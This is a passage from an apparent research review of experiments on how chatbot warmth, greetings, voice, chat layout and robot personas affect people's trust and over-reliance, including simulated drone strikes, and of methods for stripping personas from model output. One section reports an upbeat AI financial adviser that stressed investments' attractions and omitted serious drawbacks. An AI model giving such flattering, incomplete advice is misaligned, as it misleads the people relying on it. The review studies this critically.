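Unlike both of these experiments, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues' *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026) included a chatbot instructed to show as little warmth as possible. The researchers collected only ratings. Their 115 participants came from a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area, averaged 21 years old, and had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. Prompts set the chatbot's warmth and competence (capability and coherence) to a minimal, medium or maximal level for 58 participants, and varied two kinds of empathy for the other 57.

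Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised stated trust in the chatbot by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by only 0.6. Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human, raising that rating by 1.3 points, and competence had no significant effect on it. Among the empathetic chatbots, showing an understanding of the user's state of mind raised trust by about half a point, but appearing to share the user's feelings did not.

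A chatbot instructed to be barely competent presumably gave poorer answers, so people had good reason to trust it less. Warmth gave them no good reason to trust it more, so an impersonal style might remove the 0.6 points of trust that warmth added without losing anything useful. That is modest compared with the effect of coherent answers.

Nearly all of this increase came between minimal and medium warmth, and maximal warmth added almost nothing. If other models behave the same way, deleting the exclamation marks from an effusive chatbot would hardly affect trust, and a designer would have to make it much less friendly than usual to see a difference. This could also explain why the Harborview experiment found no effect of warmth on trust, since its participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth. But the pattern comes from questionnaire answers by young civilians,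 few of whom would have had much reason to act on what a chatbot told them about biology or American history.

### Greetings

*Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how a greeting, the easiest humanlike cue to delete, affects people's reliance on an AI agent. In the study, 50 people recruited through Prolific played a trivia game. On each turn, they saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I believe it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent or say that they would look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored nothing. The points did not affect participants' pay.

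Each participant played with two agents that expressed certainty and doubt in the same words, but one began half its replies with a greeting. Because the same people played with both, Zhou and colleagues could subtract each person's usual willingness to rely on a machine.

| Greeting | Change in perceived warmth | Change in reliance |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +45% | +2.5% |
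| "Thank you for the question!" | +34% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +26% | +0.1% |
| Average of all five greetings | +33% | +1.7% |

Greetings made the agent seem much warmer but increased reliance only slightly on average. The increase was statistically significant, and this is one of the few results in which a single cue changed what people did. The subject of the question had a larger effect. In another experiment by the same team, people relied about 10% more on a model for questions that involved calculation.

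Zhou and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from participants' impressions of the agent. They grouped people by how much the greetings had changed their impression of it, and the groups that came to see it as more competent also relied on it more (a correlation of 0.96, against 0.78 for warmth). The gap in reliance between groups reached 30%. These correlations use group averages, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is among individuals. The researchers also did not assign participants' impressions, so people who had done well by relying on the agent may have formed a better opinion of it afterwards.

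On a portal with two million users, even a 1.7% shift would add up to many acceptances. The game cannot show how many of them would be errors, because participants were not shown an answer to judge. A planner who can see that the recommended route crosses a demolished bridge has a reason to reject it that the trivia players lacked.

### A cheerful adviser that left things out

Critics of friendly software often cite *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025). Part of the study compared an extroverted, agreeable and open adviser with a conscientious, more reserved one, both running on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. Each of the 31 participants in this part, recruited at a university, played an investor with given preferences, discussed four companies with one adviser and ranked the companies. They then repeated the task with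 the other adviser, playing a different investor. Takayanagi and colleagues compared the rankings with those of a financial expert.

Participants' rankings matched the expert's less closely after they talked to the extroverted adviser. The average correlation was 0.12, against 0.26 with the conscientious adviser, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Participants were still more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, scoring it 5.5 out of 7 against 4.9. This looks like a clear case of people preferring a friendlier adviser that gave worse advice, and the first of the two studies by Yazan and colleagues cites it as one.

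The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. Takayanagi and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference between 0.12 and 0.26, and a ranking of four companies is a coarse measure. Across all participants, emotional trust in the two advisers was practically the same (5.2 and 5.0). The extroverted adviser scored significantly higher on emotional trust only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well, a subset of an already small group, and even they did not rate it as more competent.

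The personalities also changed the advice itself. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that it emphasized an investment's attractions and skipped over serious drawbacks. Participants may have chosen worse because they heard less about the risks, rather than because they trusted a cheerful voice too much. In a military aid, this fault would need a different remedy from over-trust. A route planner told to be upbeat might mention that a road is short but omit that it floods, and rewording its sentences afterwards would not restore the missing fact. Other researchers have found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, which is another reason to test tone and content separately.

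### A whole persona in six countries

If single cues have small effects, several together might have a larger one. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested a combination of cues on 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food.

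The researchers varied two groups of features, design and sociability. The humanlike design had a human icon, a local name (Alex in English), an informal tone with emojis, and replies that varied in speed and length. The machine-like design had a robot icon and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The more sociable chatbot showed empathy and warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task. A robot icon combined with a factual manner comes close to a stripped style, so this comparison is more useful for military purposes than one between two degrees of friendliness.

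Participants then played a trust game, in which a player decides how many points to give a partner who may not return a fair share. They gave almost the same number of points to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least. The sample was large enough for Schimmelpfennig and colleagues to rule out an average effect as large as a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally small. The persona did affect other behavior, since people wrote more messages to the humanlike version.

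The manipulation was moderate. The full humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale but seemed no more intelligent or competent. The researchers think this explains the result, because people may need to see a machine as capable and on their side before they trust it more. Their explanation fits the ratings Kadambi and colleagues collected, in which competence mattered much more than warmth.

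Effects seemed to differ by country. Brazilians who met a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust in AI and a greater wish to use it again. In Japan, the humanlike design without the added sociability lowered both. Each version had only about 100 people per country, and the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory. The trust differences they highlight are also in what people reported, not in the points they handed over. A multinational headquarters therefore has some reason to test a style on more than one nationality, but the evidence does not yet justify designing a different style for each.

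Entrusting points to a chatbot after a conversation about cooking is quite different from following its advice. The chatbot gave no recommendation that participants could accept or reject, and it made no planned errors. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to serious decisions or to spoken systems.

### "I" and the spoken voice

Style guides advise against the pronoun "I" more often than any other cue, but the evidence against it is weak. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults use a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text, with or without speech. People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the model used "I", but in only one of the contexts tested. Adding speech raised accuracy ratings overall and made the system seem more human.

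*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a later study with several of the same researchers, tested the same two cues on 1,530 American adults from four generations. Speech again raised perceived accuracy and human-likeness, and "I" again had no general effect. The cues worked in much the same way in every generation, so these results give no reason to expect 20-year-old recruits to respond to them differently from their commanders.

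Neither study recorded whether anyone acted on the information. Replacing "I" with "the system" is easy but may have no effect. Switching off a voice looks more promising, at least for reducing how credible people say the information is. However, some of the voice's extra credibility could come from the difficulty of going back over a spoken sentence or comparing it with another source, rather than from any humanlike quality.

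The effect of "I" also depends on the rest of the sentence. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" have lowered people's agreement with a model, so a rule that deletes every "I" to make the output impersonal could also delete useful warnings.

### Chat compared with a page of text

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl et al., 2024) compared a text chatbot and a voice assistant with a static encyclopedia page. People found the same information more credible when either conversational system presented it. The feeling that somebody was present statistically accounted for part of the difference.

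Participants watched or listened to what appeared to be another person's session, without asking anything themselves. Anderl and colleagues argue that taking part would strengthen the effect, since a real exchange should create a stronger sense of company. That is reasonable, but a person who can ask follow-up questions can also discover that the answers are inconsistent. According to *Participants rated the same text presented in Wikipedia lower than in ChatGPT*, an online summary of the work, the researchers also noted that mistakes are easier to see on a still page than in speech or in text that appears gradually. If so, a static layout would help users because they could read properly, whether or not they anthropomorphised the chatbot.

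According to the summary, the same participants said online encyclopedias were the most trustworthy of the three sources in general, even though they believed the chatbot's text more.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people rated the credibility of true and false medical texts laid out as a conversation with a language model, an online article, or a forum discussion. Overall, credibility ratings did not differ between the conversation and the article, but false texts seemed significantly more credible in the conversation. People still rated true texts above false ones in every layout, though the gap was smaller in the conversation than in the article.

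The article layout therefore seems to have made readers more discerning, not just warier. But the discussion forum earned the highest credibility ratings overall, and its writers were presented as people, so conversation may be persuasive whether or not a machine is talking.

Layout may also do more than polite phrases to make an aid seem human. Before their main experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's grasp of their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. An aid that drops "happy to help" but keeps up a fluent exchange would still have the cue people mentioned most. A fill-in form would remove that cue, but no one in these studies made decisions with one.

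### Which cues changed what people did

The behavioural evidence on warmth and greetings as separate cues is weak. The studies of personality and of a complete persona also recorded behaviour, but each changed several things at once. The remaining cues have only been studied through ratings.

| Cue | Behaviour | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | More agreement with wrong answers in one experiment, no detectable change in decisions in another | Slightly more trust, mostly between minimal and medium warmth |
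| Greetings | Reliance up 1.7% on average | Much warmer, slightly more competent |
| Extroverted personality | Poorer rankings of companies, with different advice | More willingness to use the adviser again |
| Name, icon and sociable manner together | No change in points entrusted, more messages | More humanlike, no overall rise in trust |
| "I" instead of "the system" | No data | More accurate in one context |
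| Speech added to text | No data | More accurate and more humanlike |
| Chat instead of a static page | No data | More credible in one study, only for false texts in another |

Speech and chat format, the cues with the most consistent ratings, are the only ones without behavioural data. Testing chat format is more urgent because military staffs mostly type.

None of these experiments made a model's usual style terse and impersonal and then measured how many wrong answers people accepted. A useful experiment would give one group the ordinary chatbot and another the same findings in a terse, impersonal format. Most of the advice would be correct, and the researchers would record every error. The experiment would also need more than three wrong answers per person, the number used in *The Decision to Verify*, which was too few to establish whether the main effect was trivial or very large.

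## Does a plainer machine get less deference in decisions to use force?

The closest experiment suggests that a plainer machine gets slightly less deference. In a simulated drone strike, people gave up their own judgement about two thirds of the time when a machine disagreed with them. They did so only slightly less often when the machine gave its verdicts in a text box than when it was a talking humanoid. The participants were civilians, and the machines were robots rather than language models. A search found no experiments that varied a language model's manner with soldiers, cadets or officers, and the few military studies of other machines mostly measured stated trust.

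### How the simulated strikes worked

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a difficult memory task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Each of the 12 trials began with eight aerial photographs of buildings, shown for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a check mark, meaning enemy fighters, and four carried a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to decide which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

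A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant judged the target again, rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The experiment recorded decisions as well as ratings, although the missile was an animation.

The robot gave random advice. It disagreed with participants in half the trials, regardless of who was right, and participants never learned whether a judgement had been correct. Before the task, the robot explained that its software processed such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decisions belonged to the participant. The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. They also said that sparing an enemy would cost civilian lives, so participants could not avoid harming civilians by never firing.

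The robot's advice was random, and people's first judgements were right about 70% of the time. With only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct judgement, so it was wrong in about 70% of disagreements rather than half. Most of the deference in this task was therefore over-reliance.

### A robot in the room and a robot on a screen

The first experiment tested 135 undergraduates with an average age of 21. For 66 of them, a life-sized humanoid robot with a moving face, arms and hands was physically present during the task. The other 69 saw a projection of the same robot at the same height. Both versions spoke, gestured and responded to the participant's choices with remarks such as "I think that's the right choice".

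Participants reversed their identification of the target in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Accuracy was 72.1% before the robot gave its opinion and fell to 53.8% in the trials where it disagreed, little better than chance. If first judgements were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, these figures imply that people abandoned roughly half of their right answers and 70% of their wrong ones. They could partly tell the two apart, but not well enough to benefit from the advice.

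Participants also deferred to the robot when deciding whether to use force. After the robot disagreed with them, their final choice to fire or withdraw went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases. They were more willing to drop a judgement of "enemy" than one of "civilian", so disagreement was more likely to prevent a strike than to lead to one. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, and Holbrook and colleagues interpret it as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

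The robot's physical presence had no detectable effect on identifications, decisions to fire or confidence. But both versions were extremely humanlike, so this result provides little evidence about a machine without a persona.

### Replacing the humanoid with a text box

The second experiment removed the humanlike features in two steps. It ran online with 423 Americans (average age 42). One group worked with the projected humanoid from the first experiment. A second group worked with an inert device with cameras, which had the humanoid's voice and made the same remarks. A third group worked with the same device, but during the task it stayed silent, did not react to participants' choices and showed its verdict ("enemy" or "ally") in a text box.

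| Average result | Humanoid | Talking device | Text-box device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 67.9% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| Rated human-likeness (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| Rated intelligence (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.97 |

Removing the face, body, voice and conversation lowered the rate of reversals by 2.8 percentage points. People deferred to the text-box device about 96% as often as to the humanoid. Each participant faced six disagreements, so the plainer machine would prevent about one reversal for every six people who completed the task. The humanoid's body had no visible effect, since people deferred to the talking device just as often. Any small effect came from the speech and reactions.

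Even that effect is uncertain. The 2.8-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points in either direction, based on a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent. Accounting for repeated decisions by the same person would widen that margin. Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the humanoid and the text box (p = 0.011), but their model also includes trials in which the robot agreed. The model's coefficients are negative, although the article describes an increase in reversals, so the percentages are a safer guide. For decisions to fire, the same comparison was borderline (p = 0.050).

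The two talking machines also put more pressure on participants. If a participant continued to disagree with them, they repeated their disagreement just before the participant chose whether to fire, whereas the text-box device did not respond to participants' choices. The machines therefore differed in persistence as well as style. A designer could make a terse aid repeat its disagreement or prevent a friendly one from doing so, but the experiment cannot show which change would matter more.

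Across all three machines, accuracy in the trials with disagreement fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. It fell because people abandoned judgements that were more often right than wrong. The researchers report accuracy only for the three machines together, so it is not clear whether people with the text box kept more of their right answers or were just slightly less likely to change any answer.

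### Why people deferred to all three machines

Participants' opinion of the machine's competence predicted their behaviour better than the machine's appearance did. In both experiments, those who rated it as more intelligent reversed more of their judgements. In the second experiment, participants also rated ability at the task on a five-point scale, giving the machine 3.78 and themselves 2.85. Removing the humanlike features barely changed ratings of the machine's intelligence, which may be why it barely changed deference.

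Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people consider whether a machine suits the task. A device with cameras seems suited to classifying photographs, so lacking a face makes little difference. They expect a humanlike adviser to have a bigger advantage in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions or negotiating. If so, removing a persona might matter more in an aid that predicts an enemy commander's next move than in one that labels vehicles.

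One objection is that deferring was reasonable. Participants who switched had an average initial confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 67 for those who did not. People have some reason to follow a machine's advice when they cannot remember a symbol, have nothing left to examine and are told that the machine was programmed for this kind of image. In principle, participants could have worked out that the advice was useless, because advice that contradicts a usually correct person half the time must be random. But few people would notice that within 12 trials, especially when they underestimated their own accuracy.

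The objection weakens the claim that people are foolishly trusting, but it doesn't affect the comparison between machines. The way a machine gave its advice made little difference, even when participants were unsure and got no feedback. Earlier work suggested that humanlike cues should matter most under those conditions.

### Confidence moved in two directions

Confidence matters in a decision to use force because a confident operator may be less likely than a doubtful one to ask for another look at the target. In both experiments, people who repeated their first judgement after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, even though the agreement was random and gave them no reason to be surer. In the second experiment, about 35% of first judgements were wrong and the robot agreed half the time, so it endorsed a mistake in roughly one trial in six. This over-trust doesn't show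 up in counts of reversals, because nobody changes their answer.

Disagreement affected people differently depending on the machine.

| Average change in confidence after disagreement | Humanoid | Text-box device |
|---|---|---|
| Participant kept their first judgement | -10.64 | -7.07 |
| Participant switched to the machine's answer | +2.58 | +6.75 |

The top row favours the plainer machine. People who rejected the text box's advice lost less confidence, which was appropriate because the advice was worthless. An operator who stays confident after one disagreement may also find it easier to resist bad advice the next time.

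The humanoid did better on the measure in the bottom row. People who switched to the text box's answer were more confident in it than people who switched to the humanoid's, although neither machine had given them any evidence. This is greater over-trust, and it would be especially dangerous in a real strike because it would come after the operator has dropped their own view and before they fire. The machine heuristic is one possible explanation, since a bare verdict on a screen may seem more objective than a talking robot's "I don't agree", but the experiment did not test this.

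Neither row is a clean comparison. The researchers assigned participants to machines, but participants chose whether to reverse their decisions, so those who did so with the text box may have differed from those who did so with the humanoid. The article also reports no separate significance test for the gap between 2.58 and 6.75. Still, the figures are a reason for anyone testing an impersonal style to record how confident people are as well as what they decide, because a style that led to slightly fewer reversals but made people more confident in each one might not be an improvement.

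### What the task leaves out

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military target identification. Participants had to remember symbols, and could not zoom in, consult another sensor or call a colleague. The study had no group without advice, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their minds just because they had a second chance. Only a handful did so after the advice agreed with them, which suggests that the number is small.

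The "plain" machine was also less plain than a stripped-down aid would be. Before switching to text for the task, it explained the rules aloud in the same conversational way as the others, so that all groups would understand them equally well. Participants rated it only 0.31 points less humanlike than the humanoid on a five-point scale, and a machine that never spoke might have produced a larger difference. The humanoid itself scored just below the middle of the scale, so there was little human-likeness to remove.

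### Soldiers and apologies

The clearest evidence that soldiers respond differently from civilians to a machine's communication style comes from a Dutch paper, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) ran the same online study with 64 civilians and with 65 military participants, all men. Participants watched videos of a search through two abandoned buildings, filmed from the searcher's point of view. A small drone flew ahead and reported in a computerised voice whether each floor was safe. It wrongly reported that the second floor was safe, and the searcher ran into a thief or a smoking bomb.

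Half the participants then heard the drone explain the fault (for example, a bad signal from its infrared camera) and add "I am sorry this put you in danger". The other half heard nothing. Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale before the error, after it, and after the drone's next report.

Among civilians, trust recovered by 0.80 points with the apology and 0.34 without it. Among military participants, the apology had no significant effect. In a debriefing, some of them explained that soldiers admit mistakes with phrases such as "I was wrong" but seldom say "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues conclude that the way an aid communicates should fit the organisation that uses it.

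This is encouraging for an impersonal style, because the courtesy that repaired civilians' trust may have no effect on soldiers, who would then lose nothing if it were removed. But the study is too small to establish that apologies don't affect soldiers' trust. With about 30 military participants in each group, it could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers analysed soldiers and civilians separately without testing whether their responses differed. The apology also combined an explanation with regret, so we don't know how soldiers would have reacted to the technical explanation alone, which is what an impersonal aid would give.

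*Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2022) used a task resembling a first-person shooter, in which a robot failed to detect an approaching enemy. Expressing regret was crucial to restoring trust, and it worked best together with an explanation. The abstract does not identify the participants as soldiers. Restoring trust is not always desirable, since users may have good reason to trust an aid less after it misses an enemy.

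In the Dutch drone study, each participant saw one drone that attached a figure to its reports, such as "70% certainty", and one that did not. Both soldiers and civilians rated the drone that gave figures slightly higher (3.54 against 3.35 among soldiers). An impersonal aid could also give percentages, since they don't require a persona. The ratings do not show that the figure helped anyone decide when to believe the drone, because participants only watched the search and never had to choose whether to go forward.

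### A humanlike or machinelike partner in a house search

*The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024) is one of two related pieces of work that varied a robot's whole manner in a simulated military mission. In its experiment, 54 people searched houses in virtual reality with a robot partner that communicated in either a humanlike or a machinelike style. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their trust before the robot made a mistake, after the mistake or at the end.

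Benerink's (2021) bachelor's thesis, *The psycho-social requirements for trust in human-agent teams*, helps explain why such experiments can disagree. People who watched an online video of a humanlike drone rated it as more intelligent, likeable and trustworthy than a machinelike one. When people went on a virtual mission with the drone, ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. The task may have distracted them from the drone's manner, or the smaller sample typical of virtual reality studies may have hidden a difference. The mission may overlap with the treadmill experiment, so the two null results should not count as independent confirmation. Neither abstract describes the participants as military, and both studies measured stated trust.

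### Cadets and the source of advice

Experiments with American cadets have recorded decisions, but they varied who or what gave the advice rather than how it sounded. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 cadets work for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a command-post simulation. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

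The cadets then considered a fictional war and chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After their first choice, the assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. In response, 48.8% of the cadets with the robot and 47.6% of those with the human changed their choice. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, nearly all of those who had changed their choice changed it again.

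The real person had no more influence than the robot, which suggests only tentatively that a robot's imitation of a person adds little. The groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 points in either direction. The robot was humanlike in both face and manner, and there was no plain machine for comparison. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so cadets who changed their minds were not necessarily over-relying on the adviser. Some cadets did distinguish between the advisers when they explained their choices. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

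In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point on a task with right answers. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

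Calling the adviser an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to how often the cadets switched. They switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. The paper's text and its summary table give different overall switching rates, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The pattern suggests that a statement about an aid's test record could influence officers more than a humanlike label, although the survey did not vary tone, courtesy or persona. Such a statement would improve calibration only if it were true, and in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description.

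Cadets also over-relied on the algorithm less than 702 young, university-educated civilians who had taken the same test in nine countries. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong algorithmic advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets were less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, but the study involved no chatbot. The civilians took the test three years earlier than the cadets, before ChatGPT had made such advice familiar, so military training may not explain the whole gap.

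Both over-reliance figures are far below the rates at which people gave in to the robots in the drone simulation. The measures are not directly comparable, because some of the wrong advice about aircraft matched what the person already thought. But the aircraft figures come from the easier images, where participants could check the wings and tail against a guide, while the drone operators had only a fading memory of a symbol. If that difference explains even part of the gap, giving operators something to check would reduce over-reliance much more than replacing a talking robot with a text box, which lowered it by only a few points.

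## How is the persona taken out of a language model's answers?

Designers can remove a persona by instructing the model, training it further, changing the interface, or introducing the tool to its users differently. Instructions take the least effort, but their effect can fade during a long conversation. Training should last longer, but it can change the content of answers as well as their tone. None of the studies set out to test military staff, and only one recorded whether people followed a model's answers. The others collected edits, preferences or ratings, or measured the text alone.

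### The 28 edits

The fullest list of possible edits comes largely from ordinary readers. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) recruited 350 American adults through Prolific and gave each four answers written by language models. Participants highlighted the words that seemed humanlike, explained why, and rewrote the answer to make it less humanlike. The researchers combined these rewrites with proposals from earlier papers into a list of 28 types of edit, 13 of which came only from the participants.

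The inventory links each edit to the human traits it counters, such as feelings or a sense of self. Many edits counter several traits, so it is easier to apply the list by looking at what an editor does to the text.

| Group | Edits | What the editor does | Content at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | 5 | Removes "I", "my" and "we", and claims to a body or a past | Whose view a statement expresses |
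| Courtesy and chat | 5 | Removes greetings, slang and customer-service phrases, and makes the wording formal or mechanical | Very little |
| Empathy | 2 | Removes sympathy, compliments and questions about the user's views | Questions that would clarify the request |
| Opinion | 6 | Removes opinions, moral judgements, advice and cultural knowledge, and adds sources or qualifiers to contested claims | The recommendation |
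| Claims of thought | 6 | Removes "I think", speculation, self-assessment, doubt and unrequested detail | Forecasts, warnings and levels of confidence |
| Disclosure | 3 | Adds that the writer is a machine, how it works or what it cannot do | None, but the answer gets longer |

The remaining edit corrects mistakes, because participants regarded spelling and factual errors as human.

Some of the edits change more than tone. One participant deleted "I agree that" from a sentence saying Taylor Swift is one of the greatest pop artists, which made an opinion look like a fact. Participants also removed direct advice such as "you need to", which makes sense for a general chatbot but would take away the main product of a decision aid. Another target is speculation about the future, which includes every estimate of when fuel will run out.

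Participants found even "Confidence: 100%" humanlike, because it suggested to them an ability to feel doubt. A designer who applied the whole list would therefore delete figures like the "70% certainty" that the drone in the Dutch study attached to its reports, although most engineers would consider a percentage very impersonal. Participants also treated hedges inconsistently, tending to remove them from factual statements and add them to contested ones, usually to make the sentence more accurate.

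Disclosure can also leave part of the persona in place. When a model claimed to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012, one participant changed "teenager" to "AI". The new sentence discloses that a machine wrote it but still implies that the machine lived through those years as a person would.

The inventory records what people think sounds human, but it does not show that the edits work. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues did not test whether new readers found the rewritten answers less humanlike or relied on them less. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed edits to a system's output, only five tested whether the edits reduced anthropomorphism.

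### A fuel estimate, edited line by line

In an invented example, a logistics officer asks how long the fuel at a depot will last, and a chatbot replies:

> Great question! I know how stressful resupply planning can be. I've gone through the depot's figures, and I think we've got about 36 hours of fuel left. I'm not totally sure, though, because B Company's usage is missing. I'd bring the next convoy forward if I were you. Want me to draft the request?

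Nearly every phrase matches an edit in the inventory. The third column gives a replacement that removes the humanlike wording but keeps the information.

| Original words | Edit | Replacement | What plain deletion would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | Remove conversational cues | None | Nothing |
| "I know how stressful resupply planning can be." | Remove empathy | None | Nothing |
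| "I've gone through the depot's figures" | Remove claims of human action, add a source | "Source: depot stock record, 0600." | Where the figure comes from |
| "I think we've got about 36 hours of fuel left." | Remove "I", "we" and the verb of thought | "Fuel remaining: about 36 hours at recorded use." | The estimate itself |
| "I'm not totally sure, though, because B Company's usage is missing." | Remove expressions of uncertainty | "B Company's use missing; actual time may be shorter." | The doubt and the reason for it |
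| "I'd bring the next convoy forward if I were you." | Remove advice | "Recommendation: bring next convoy forward." | The recommendation |
| "Want me to draft the request?" | Remove interest in the user's views | A button on the screen | The offer of a draft |

Put together, the replacements read:

> Fuel remaining: about 36 hours at recorded use. Source: depot stock record, 0600. B Company's use missing; actual time may be shorter. Recommendation: bring next convoy forward.

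This version has 27 words, half as many as the original, and keeps everything that matters to the officer. If a designer deleted the doubt and the advice instead of rewording them, the answer would be "Fuel remaining: 36 hours." Suppose the depot holds 54,000 litres and the recorded units burn 1,500 litres an hour, which gives 36 hours. If B Company burns another 300 litres an hour, the fuel will last only 30 hours, and an officer relying on the shortest answer would plan for six hours too many.

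The first two edits and the pronoun edits are safe to automate because the words they affect carry no information about fuel. The other edits require a person or program to recognise that "I'm not totally sure" refers to a missing return, which a rule that just removes humanlike phrases cannot do.

### Measuring humanlike tone

Nobody can check every answer by hand, so a designer needs an automatic measure of tone. Cheng and colleagues offer one in *HUMT DUMT*. Their measure, HumT, is based on the idea that some text sounds like something "he" or "she" would say, while other text sounds more like the contents of a sign, a manual or a printout. They use GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable a text is after the words "He said", "She said" and "It said". For a text *s*, the score is

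HumT(*s*) = ln [ (P("He said *s*") + P("She said *s*")) / P("It said *s*") ]

where P is the probability, averaged over 100 runs, and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher score means a more humanlike text.

The paper uses "Hello!" as its example but does not give the probabilities, so these figures are invented. Suppose GPT-2 assigns a probability of 4 in a million to "He said Hello!", 5 in a million to "She said Hello!" and 3 in a million to "It said Hello!". The ratio is (4 + 5) / 3 = 3, and the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. A line of computer code might have probabilities of 1, 1 and 4 in a million. Its ratio would be 0.5 and its score about −0.69.

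The formula adds the probabilities for two human phrases and divides by the probability for one nonhuman phrase, so a text equally probable in all three cases would score ln 2, or about 0.69, rather than zero. Comparing two versions of an answer is therefore safer than interpreting one score alone. Zero still works as a rough dividing line. When four students sorted texts into humanlike and non-humanlike, their labels were significantly related to the sign of the score. The students already knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human.

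Average differences between real answers are small. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries compared models' answers. The paper reports mean scores there of 0.08 for preferred answers and 0.04 for rejected ones, but concludes that the preferred answers were 4% less humanlike. A higher score means more humanlike, so the means contradict the conclusion. Preferred answers score lower in the paper's other results, so the two means are almost certainly swapped. The gap is still about 4%, since e^0.08 is about 4% larger than e^0.04.

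GPT-2 processes only the first 300 characters of a text, roughly 50 words, so a friendly sign-off at the end of a one-page staff summary does not affect the score. Across the datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with social closeness, only 0.45 with warmth, and −0.80 with status. Text with a low score therefore tends to sound as if it comes from someone more important, and a designer who pursued low scores to reduce over-trust might accidentally produce a more authoritative voice.

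### Instructions to the model

The simplest way to change the tone is to write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This requires no access to the model's internals, so a headquarters could try it on a commercial chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried several prompts as an alternative to training, but the answers often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic", with awkward wording, and people recruited through Prolific disliked them. The researchers suspect that mentioning human closeness in the prompt, even to forbid it, makes the model imitate a robot. A prompt that specifies a format, such as "give the estimate, the source, any missing data and the recommendation", might avoid this, but they do not report testing one.

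A second problem is persona drift, in which the model gradually returns to its usual manner or slides into another. As a conversation grows, the original instruction makes up a smaller share of the text the model processes and may have less influence on the next answer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. Newer models still drift.

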